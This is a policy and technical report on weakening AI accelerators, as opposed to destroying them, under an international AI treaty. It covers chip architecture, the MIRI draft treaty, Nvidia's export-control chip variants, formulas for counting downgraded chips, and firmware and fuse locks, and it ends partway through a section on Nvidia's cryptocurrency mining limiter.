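# Downgrading AI accelerators instead of destroying them: methods, reversibility and inspection

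## What an AI chip is made of, and why a treaty might weaken it instead of destroying it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the large mathematical models behind current AI systems. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. Developers use accelerators for training, which adjusts a model's numbers using data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers. Training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators working together, and very few companies can make the chips, so people who want governments to limit AI by treaty mostly propose controlling the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. One of the eight is a complete treaty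 text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty article by article, with the reasons for each.

A treaty of this kind would leave its members with more chips than they may freely run. They could destroy the surplus, store it under watch, or downgrade it and keep using it for work the treaty permits. Downgrading (or conversion) means deliberately and lastingly reducing what an existing chip or server can do. It saves part of the value of very expensive equipment, but the owner may be able to restore a weakened chip, and other governments need some way to find out.

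### From die to cluster

The innermost part of an accelerator is the die, a piece of silicon a few centimetres across that holds the circuits. Its main circuits multiply large tables of numbers, since a neural network consists mostly of such tables. Engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). This speed depends on the precision of the numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The die also has a small amount of very fast memory, called SRAM, beside the arithmetic units.

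A large model's numbers (its weights) do not fit in that SRAM. Manufacturers therefore seal the die into a package beside several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists five HBM stacks on the H100, of a type that delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second per stack. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip has eight, of a type that reaches 2,048. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid HBM by filling very large dies with SRAM, but language models soon became too large for those chips and both companies had to add external memory.

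The package sits on a circuit board with the parts that regulate its power, and a small storage chip holds firmware, the low-level software that starts and configures the device. One H100 draws about 700 watts. A typical server holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards. Nvidia's NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips let each accelerator reach the memory of the other seven at high speed, so software can treat the eight almost as one large accelerator. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses the same kind of connections to link 72 accelerators in a rack. Network cables and switches join hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts.

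The farther data is from the die, the more slowly the die can read it. Its own SRAM is fastest, followed by its HBM, the memory of a neighbouring chip in the same server over NVLink, and the memory of a chip across the building. Much of the skill in running large models is arranging the work so that little data has to travel over the slower paths. Downgrading a chip means slowing or closing one of these paths, or slowing the chip's arithmetic.

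### What training and inference each need

Training a language model repeats one cycle. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, software measures the error and calculates a small correction for every weight, and the chips apply the corrections. When thousands of chips share the work, each processes different data, so they have to combine their corrections. With ordinary methods they do this in every cycle, and each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself, so a training cluster needs fast links throughout.

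Clustering chips speeds up training. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. By their calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, while 10,000 would take 1.2 days.

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole question at once, which, as Ma and Patterson explain, resembles training and is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic. During decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chips must move all of a conventional model's weights from HBM to the die again, along with the key-value cache, a growing store of data about the conversation so far. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

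*MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a modelling tool for such systems, reports that when a small model answers one request on one accelerator, 10 percent more memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by 8.8 percent, while 10 percent more arithmetic speed does not shorten it. The bandwidth a model needs is roughly the size of its weights divided by the time allowed per token. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so writing a token every 50 milliseconds requires 140 ÷ 0.05 = 2,800 gigabytes per second, 1.4 times what Nvidia's older A100 supplies.

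Those 140 gigabytes also exceed the 80 gigabytes on one H100, so even this mid-sized model needs at least two linked chips. Inference therefore depends on links too. Training networks prioritize data volume, but Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than volume during decode, when the messages between chips are small and frequent.

A given cut therefore affects training a model and running one unequally. Slower arithmetic lengthens training and prefill, the stage in which a model processes the prompt. It barely affects decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, until arithmetic becomes the tighter limit. Less memory bandwidth slows decode first, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) ranks memory bandwidth first among hardware needs for serving users. Lower bandwidth between servers slows training first, so negotiators who wanted to stop the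 creation of new models while keeping existing AI services running would target those connections. These effects overlap considerably. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) names memory and communication as common bottlenecks in large-scale training as well, and serving many users in one batch makes decode depend less on memory.

### Destroy, store or convert

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, responded in a short online post to the common objection that nobody could enforce a US-China deal to slow AI. He argued that it would be easy to enforce a deal in which each side destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. An inspector can see that a chip is in pieces, but it is much harder to show that a working chip is not helping to advance AI. Greenblatt granted that a well-run comprehensive deal would probably be better,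 because it would leave the computing power available for safety research or ordinary economic activity.

In the replies, one reader suggested the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as a possible model. Another answered that surplus warheads are worth nothing to an economy, apart from uranium that can be diluted into reactor fuel, whereas even very old accelerators can do some civilian work, so destroying them is a permanent loss. The case for conversion starts from this loss, which is a fair argument against destroying everything. But the second reader didn't estimate how much old chips are worth, and a government that fears the other side's chips may give up a good deal of civilian value to be rid of them.

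The other objection is that chips are hard to count. Greenblatt thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's stock to within 5 percent. A reader doubted it, noting that two public estimates of Huawei's chip production for 2025, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and from Bloomberg, differed by 50 percent. Counting errors also matter more as the cuts get deeper. Suppose each side must destroy 90 percent of the chips it declares, and one side hides 5 percent of its stock. It keeps a tenth of the declared 95 percent plus the hidden 5, or 14.5 percent of its original stock, when the deal intended 10 percent.

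Conversion does nothing about hidden chips, which stay at full strength whatever happens to the declared ones. Treaty proposals therefore emphasize a register of chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan's demand that both countries know where all the chips are, so that neither can cheat. Existing records are a reasonably good starting point. Of the 20.2 million chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

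Storing chips leaves their performance intact, so a government that leaves the treaty can plug a stored H100 back in and use it at full capacity. The MIRI draft requires chips whose use nobody can verify to be switched off, with inspectors or other approved means continually confirming that they stay off. This costs money every year and yields no computing. The risk from a stockpile does fall over time if the treaty also controls newer chips, because accelerators usually have a working life of only a few years and older chips lose much of their importance as newer ones appear.

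Conversion falls between the two. Nvidia has designed several weakened accelerators for the Chinese market to stay within US export controls, but it built those limits in at the factory, whereas conversion would weaken chips already installed in servers. Treaty proposals have mostly considered a milder version. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or delay between chips in five of the eight proposals they reviewed, and limits on arithmetic speed or precision in two. They class all of these as controls within facilities that inspectors already monitor. In their scheme, chips found in hiding would be either monitored or dismantled.

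### What the MIRI draft does with surplus chips

Scher and colleagues count computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 15,824 (989 × 16) in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls use. TPP is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network joins them for a common task.

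Members have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Large data centres can stay where they are, under their existing owners. The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many, and the chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training requires approval. A lower threshold would cover more clusters but would be much harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are hard to find.

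These definitions leave very little room for a downgrade. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would still be a covered cluster if their owner cut the links between them, because the 24 chips would be in one place. They would also still be covered if the owner drastically slowed their arithmetic, because they would still have 1,920 gigabytes of memory. Article V forbids moving the servers to separate sites to escape the definition.

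Under Article V, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction. Members may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell components without permission. The text accepts only destruction or "rendering permanently inoperable", so an H100 that has lost three quarters of its ability is treated the same as a new one. Negotiators could change this without restructuring the treaty, since the draft leaves the approved methods to an annex and lets the technical body propose new definitions.

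Scher and colleagues use weakened chips only inside the monitored facilities. Article VII lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips, as well as each chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision, mainly so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. The arrangement relies on inspectors being there to notice if an operator quietly lifts a limit, so the limits themselves could be quite easy to undo.

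The draft treaty is strict about chips outside monitored sites for two reasons. The first is that current chips have poor security. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around remote monitoring, and for now they see no feasible alternative to gathering the chips in monitored sites except physically destroying all of them. This argument applies most strongly to downgrades that exist only as firmware settings. It is weaker for downgrades that remove parts from the board, which depend on how hard the parts are to put back. The second reason is that broken chips can be repaired. The draft's appendix suggests that governments buy broken accelerators at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and runs them in secret. Deliberately weakened chips could perhaps be restored too.

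The same people do not recommend destroying all chips and the factories that make them, although they think it would lengthen breakout time, the interval between a government's decision to break the treaty and its success in building the forbidden system. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild after such destruction, but might need very little time if the chips still existed. They accept the shorter warning because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and because letting countries keep running chips under supervision gives them a reason to join.

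A downgrade would lengthen the warning by the time it takes to undo. For a large cluster, that would be nearly all the warning, because 10,000 restored H100s could do enough training to break the draft's ban in little more than a day.

### Adding controls to existing chips

Some proposals would keep chips in use by adding hardware to them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that sits alongside the accelerator. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory for later checking, or control which other chips it can talk to. An enclosure would protect both and could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

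In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose starting with a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. Owners would register their chips, and Aarne and Petrie hope manufacturers could then recall and retrofit "some fraction" of them. Devices with the new controls that later failed would be destroyed at a trusted facility, so even a plan built around retrofitting involves some destruction. An unspecified share of chips would be registered but not retrofitted.

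The estimated timelines are long for a treaty that might be wanted quickly. Drawing on a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand secret cheating by a state. Replacing the old chips with new ones might then take about four more years. Retrofitting would be faster, at one to two years if governments already track the chips, for a total of three to seven years including development. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the 2024 report. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

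In those years, the MIRI draft offers owners a choice between resident inspection and an off switch. A downgrade might fill part of the gap because it is easier to engineer. It only has to be hard to reverse, whereas a retrofitted control has to keep working for years against an owner who has the chip and strong reasons to defeat the control. A downgrade also doesn't require a new processor that rival governments must first learn to trust.

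### Four questions to ask of any downgrade

Whether a downgrade deserves any of the credit that the draft reserves for destruction depends on what capability it removes, what use it leaves, how hard it is to reverse, and how an inspector can check it. At one extreme, a destroyed chip can do nothing and nobody can repair it, so an inspector has to check it only once. A switched-off chip is also useless while it is off, but a technician can turn it back on in minutes, so somebody has to keep watching it.

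How much capability a downgrade removes depends on the job, so an estimate has to name the job as well as a percentage. Halving an H100's arithmetic speed would roughly double the time for training limited by arithmetic, but it might not slow a chatbot serving one user at a time. The owner can also make up for a loss in each chip by using more chips, unless the downgrade makes it harder to combine them.

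The uses left to a weakened chip matter both commercially and for safety. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for inference alone to speed the arrival of superintelligence much. Models have become far more capable since then. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can do serious harm merely by running, or can automate much of AI development, a treaty has to control inference too. At that point, a chip that can only run models is no longer safe to leave in use.

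Reversal cost covers the money, time, skill and parts needed to undo the change, and the share of chips that engineers ruin in trying. Suppose a country converts 900,000 of its million H100s and keeps 100,000 at full strength. If it can secretly restore a tenth of the converted chips, it has 190,000 working H100s, almost twice its allowance. If half of the chips it tries to restore are ruined, the same attempt leaves it with 145,000. Expense alone may not deter a government that thinks the gain is large enough. Lost time and ruined chips are harder to replace, and if the work needs rare parts, other countries can watch for them.

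How often inspectors need to visit depends on how long a downgrade takes to reverse. Annual visits are too infrequent if a workshop can undo the change in a month, but they may be enough if undoing it takes two years and a specialised factory. In that second case, inspectors would probably need to open only a random sample of chips. Inspectors also need to know what a restored chip looks like, since an owner who has reversed a downgrade will try to make the chip look and behave as if it were still downgraded during inspections.

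## What export-control versions of AI chips had removed

Since 2022, Nvidia has designed weakened chips to comply with US export limits, and Chinese companies have bought more than a million of them. Several match an American product except for one or two deliberate cuts, so they are good evidence of what a particular cut takes away. Nvidia tailored each cut to the wording of the export rules, which the US government rewrote several times.

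### The 2022 limit on links

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the first limits. From that October, exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send China a chip that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The 600 gigabytes included traffic in both directions but not traffic to and from the chip's memory.

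Nvidia's A100 had a performance score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The export controls applied only to chips that met both the performance and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed the same and slowed the links. In China it sold the A800 in place of the A100, and later the H800 in place of the H100, both with links of 400 gigabytes per second.

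The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden link speed, so a limit that customers could lift with new software would not have exempted Nvidia's chips. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the threshold. Negotiators could use the same wording for a downgrade, but it covers only changes made through software, not physical changes such as soldering on replacement parts.

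### Total processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China to stay within the link limit. The Bureau confirmed that link speed would no longer decide whether a chip needed a licence. The new tests were TPP and performance density, which depend only on arithmetic performance.

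The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the definition in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The TPP formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry usually counts each one as two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations with half as many bits, which gives the same result. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for the H100, which assumes the chip can skip zeros, but the definition excludes such figures.

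Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. CSET reports that the memory stacks do not count towards this area. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters can use a lighter procedure, in which they notify the government before shipping, for weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density test, buyers could have matched one large chip with several small, efficient ones. CSET explains that lowering the TPP limit instead would have caught old data-centre chips and game cards that officials did not want to control. Graphics cards not designed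 or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800, and then they need only the lighter procedure.

The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so the new rule ended its sale. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, it had been on the market for nearly seven months. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and, with a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9. Both numbers are just below the thresholds for required notification, which are a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2.

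### What Nvidia cut

The table compares each original chip with its version for China. The figures come from Nvidia's published specifications, except those for the RTX Pro 6000D, which come from press reports. The arithmetic speeds of the RTX cards are calculated from Nvidia's advertised AI performance.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
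|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| RTX 5090 | about 419 | about 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 | none |
| RTX 5090 D | about 297 | about 4,750 | 32 | 1,792 | none |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | about 297 | about 4,750 | 24 | 1,344 | none |
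| RTX Pro 6000 | about 500 | about 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 | none |
| RTX Pro 6000D | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | 84 | 1,398 | none |

The reduced link speed of 400 gigabytes per second corresponds to eight working NVLink connections, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second. An A100 has 12 of these connections and an H100 has 18. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers from 34 trillion operations per second to about one. Physicists need 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, including simulations of weapons, but AI developers hardly use it.

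The H20 is 85 percent slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has more memory. Its 96 gigabytes equal six stacks of 16, while the H100 has five. CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, after the factory has finished the die, so one design can yield several products. They usually do this with a fuse on the die, which permanently records that a circuit is off.

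The RTX cards are graphics cards for games and workstations that can also run AI models. The RTX 5090 D has as many processing cores as the 5090 and runs games about as well, so its cut of roughly 29 percent is specific to AI arithmetic. That cut brings the card's TPP just under 4,800. For the V2, Nvidia also removed a quarter of the memory and a quarter of the bandwidth, consistent with a board that carries 12 memory chips instead of 16. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D's bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second was just below a new US limit of 1,400.

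### Training DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. DeepSeek had to work around the slower links between the chips.

Each chip in an H100 server can move 450 gigabytes per second in each direction over NVLink, nine times the 50 it can send to other servers over a typical network card. In an H800 server, the NVLink speed is 200, four times the network speed. Nvidia had not slowed the network between servers, so DeepSeek lost communication speed only within each eight-chip server.

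V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and use only eight of them for any one token. The data for a token must therefore travel to whichever chips hold those eight, which creates a great deal of traffic. DeepSeek's technical report describes several remedies:

- The engineers allowed each token to use experts in at most four servers, which limited traffic on the slower network.
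- They reserved 20 of the 132 processing cores on each H800 for managing communication, and programmed them at a lower level than Nvidia's usual tools allow.
- They arranged the training schedule so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.
- They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much space as 16-bit ones.

DeepSeek estimated that the whole effort took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments. The $5.6 million is also far less than the price of the cluster, which would be about $64 million for 2,048 chips at Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

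Cutting link speed by more than half therefore did not stop a skilled team from training a leading model. It is harder to say how much the cut slowed them, because nobody has published the same training run on H100s. The team reserved 15 percent of each chip's cores for communication, but an H100 cluster would have needed some cores for that too. IFP thinks Chinese firms would probably have built strong models much sooner with full access to American chips, and it quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Both statements are about chip supply in general, so they are weak evidence about the effect of slower links.

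The H800 kept all of the H100's memory and its full arithmetic performance except at 64-bit precision. Its link speed was cut only mildly, to 400 gigabytes per second, so it offers a fairly narrow lesson for treaties. Negotiators who wanted to prevent training would have to cut link speed much further and also limit the network between servers.

### Slow arithmetic with fast memory

Nvidia made the opposite trade with the H20, which has 15 percent of an H100's TPP but 20 percent more memory and 19 percent more memory bandwidth. IFP, relying on estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, though much slower at training a model from scratch. The inference speedup is close to the increase in memory bandwidth, as one would expect when the chip spends most of decode waiting for data from memory. The speedup should shrink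 for long prompts, or when the chip serves many users at once, because arithmetic speed then matters more.

IFP objects to the rules mainly because they date from a period when inference played a small part in developing AI. Developers now use finished models to generate training data. They also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, need more inference per answer. A chip that is poor at training models from scratch can still contribute a lot to this work.

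Some companies may have trained large models on H20s as well. IFP suspects that Tencent used them to train Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The direct evidence is modest, consisting of a code repository that mentions H20s but gives instructions only for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that is already trained. IFP calculated that a cluster of 2,700 H20s, about the largest that US rules on supercomputers allowed in China, would have needed four to nine months to train the model. If Tencent worked faster, it must have used more chips, and the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second for linking them.

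IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the tests in the rules. It also proposed controlling any data-centre chip that contains memory which already needs a licence when sold separately. The existing control on high-bandwidth memory explicitly exempts memory that a manufacturer has sealed into a package with a processor, so a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the H20's memory stacks alone but not to buy them inside an H20.

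### How to count a downgraded chip

Scher and colleagues use TPP to define the H100-equivalent, and many analysts count computing power in a similar way. The TPP formula has no term for memory or links, so an H800 counts as 1.0 H100-equivalents, the same as an H100, and an H20 counts as 0.15. An H100 with every memory stack removed would still count as 1.0, although it could not hold a useful model. A government that downgraded a million H100s this way would get no credit under a treaty limit expressed in TPP.

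Some cuts to arithmetic speed also leave TPP unchanged. TPP is the highest of a chip's scores at different precisions, so an owner could halve the chip's 16-bit speed without lowering its rating, as long as 8-bit arithmetic still ran at full speed. Export law takes the speed from the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an H100 with most of its circuits switched off would keep its rating of 15,824 until someone issued a new manual or brochure.

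The MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes greatly reduces how many chips like the H20 an owner could keep. Counting only arithmetic performance, a cluster of 106 H20s would stay within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but a cluster of 14 would exceed the memory limit. Downgrading only a chip's memory would still not let an owner keep more of them, because a cluster that exceeds either limit is covered.

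An alternative is to rate each type of converted chip separately for each kind of work, measured against an H100. The H20 would rate about 0.15 for training work limited by arithmetic and about 1.2 for inference. In April 2025, IFP wrote about a pending order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. Those chips amount to 195,000 H100-equivalents by the training rating and about 1.56 million by the inference rating. A treaty that restricts only training could reasonably use the lower figure, but the higher one is prudent if the treaty also restricts inference.

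These ratings assume that the chip stays downgraded. To allow for cheating, negotiators could add the share of chips that an owner might secretly restore:

count per chip = r + s × (1 − r)

Here r is the fraction of its original ability that a chip keeps, and s is the share of chips that the owner could restore before other countries reacted. Suppose a country converts 900,000 H100s so that each keeps 15 percent of its ability. If the owner could restore none of them, they would count as 135,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner could restore a tenth of them, each would count as 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.235, and the total would rise to 211,500. If s is 1, the converted chips count as unmodified H100s, as in the MIRI draft. The formula ignores chips that the owner ruins in the attempt, so it errs toward overcounting.

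The hard part is estimating s, and the sale of weakened chips to China offers little help with that.

### From weakened chips to older ones

US policy on the H20 reversed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip to China, shortly after IFP called for a halt to the shipments. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September the regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.

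The US government then stopped asking for weaker versions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its main example is Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and gives its memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

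To be exported to China, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and a US laboratory must test samples first. Exports to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Tom's Hardware notes that this limit effectively rules out versions made only for China, because they would have no American sales. Exporters must declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link bandwidth and peak power, and explain any change to these specifications since the model's launch. A treaty register could use nearly the same list, since most of Nvidia's cuts would change at least one of these specifications.

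China bought few H200s. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that the United States had approved more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US allowance was probably up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, sources told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

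On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China.

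Beijing's refusals are a poor guide to how useful a weakened chip is. It turned away the H20, which had lost most of its arithmetic speed, and then restricted the H200, which had not been downgraded. Its stated aim was to depend less on American technology, and Chinese companies wanted more chips throughout.

### Why factory versions are a poor model for conversion

Nvidia downgraded its chips within its own supply chain, so it could choose which parts of a die to leave working and, in the H20, add memory. A treaty body would have to downgrade finished chips without the manufacturer's production tools, or persuade the manufacturer to help.

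Nvidia also had a reason not to restore an H800 to full strength, since doing so would have put its export business at risk. Under a treaty, however, the government holding the chips might want them restored, and it might be able to order its own chipmaker to do the work. For the United States, that chipmaker could be Nvidia, which knows the most about how to undo the cuts.

Chinese buyers had a reason to restore their chips, but they also had easier ways to get computing power, such as smuggling chips or using data centres abroad. The 2023 rule cites reports of Chinese companies using such data centres through foreign subsidiaries. If few buyers tried to undo Nvidia's limits, this may only mean that it was not worth the effort. A treaty that closed the other routes would make restoration much more attractive.

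Nvidia also cut as little as the rules allowed. The H20's TPP is 32 points under its threshold, and the RTX 5090 D's is about 50 points under its own. A converter would aim to leave the owner with much less performance. DeepSeek's success on H800s is therefore evidence that small cuts to links are ineffective, but it is weak evidence of what a team could do with chips that had no links.

Export controls apply mainly at the point of sale. During the consultation on the 2022 rule, one commenter warned that a Chinese operator could buy the parts and then quietly upgrade a computer past the supercomputer threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it would keep naming organisations of concern and expected exporters to take reasonable care in checking their customers, but it did not propose to inspect the machines. IFP complained in 2025 that the United States still had no effective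 oversight of where exported chips ended up. A conversion treaty would have to check converted chips for as long as they remained useful.

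## Switching off features with fuses, firmware and licences

The cheapest way to weaken an accelerator that is already in a server is to switch off some of its parts without removing them. The circuits still work, so anyone who defeats the lock that keeps them off can reverse the downgrade. The table lists five kinds of lock, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Lock | What enforces it | Who can lift it | Can it go on a chip already sold? |
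|---|---|---|---|
| Driver setting | Software on the server | Anyone who controls the server | Yes, in minutes |
| Signed firmware | A signature check when the chip starts | Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key | Yes, if the manufacturer signs the new firmware |
| Renewable licence | Firmware that stops or slows the chip when its allowance runs out | The regulator that signs licences, or the manufacturer | Yes, by firmware update, if the chip has secure memory |
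| Fuse on the die | A permanent mark in the silicon | Nobody, if the circuits obey the fuse directly | Sometimes, with the manufacturer's help |
| Cut circuit | A missing connection | Nobody, short of rebuilding the connection | In principle, one chip at a time in a laboratory |

### Drivers and signed firmware

A server's operating system controls an accelerator through a program called a driver. Whoever runs the server can replace the driver, so a limit that exists only in the driver works only if the owner is willing to keep it.

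*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that firmware is harder to replace because many chips have Secure Boot. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a private key. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and doesn't run firmware that fails. Many chips also have rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up, which stops owners from going back to older firmware.

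*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) cites an Nvidia product brief that describes firmware signing and a minimum firmware version on the H100. Nvidia could therefore probably weaken H100s that it sold years ago by signing firmware with a lower speed limit. Owners would install it and raise the minimum version so that the chip rejects the older firmware. A treaty body could not do this alone because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses security keys onto each H100 during manufacture and the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

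Such a lock can fail in several ways. If Nvidia signs a version with a flaw, any chip whose minimum version is still low enough can run it indefinitely. Someone could steal the signing key, or an employee could sign a doctored version. Someone with physical access can disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check, which may let unsigned firmware through if the chip has no protection against this. Petrie expected physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

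For a treaty, the signing key may be the bigger worry, because a government could order its own chipmaker, such as Nvidia or Huawei, to sign unlocked firmware.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card that was supposed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. The limiter cut the card's mining speed from about 40–45 million attempts per second at the mining puzzle to 20–25 million. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented users from removing the limit.

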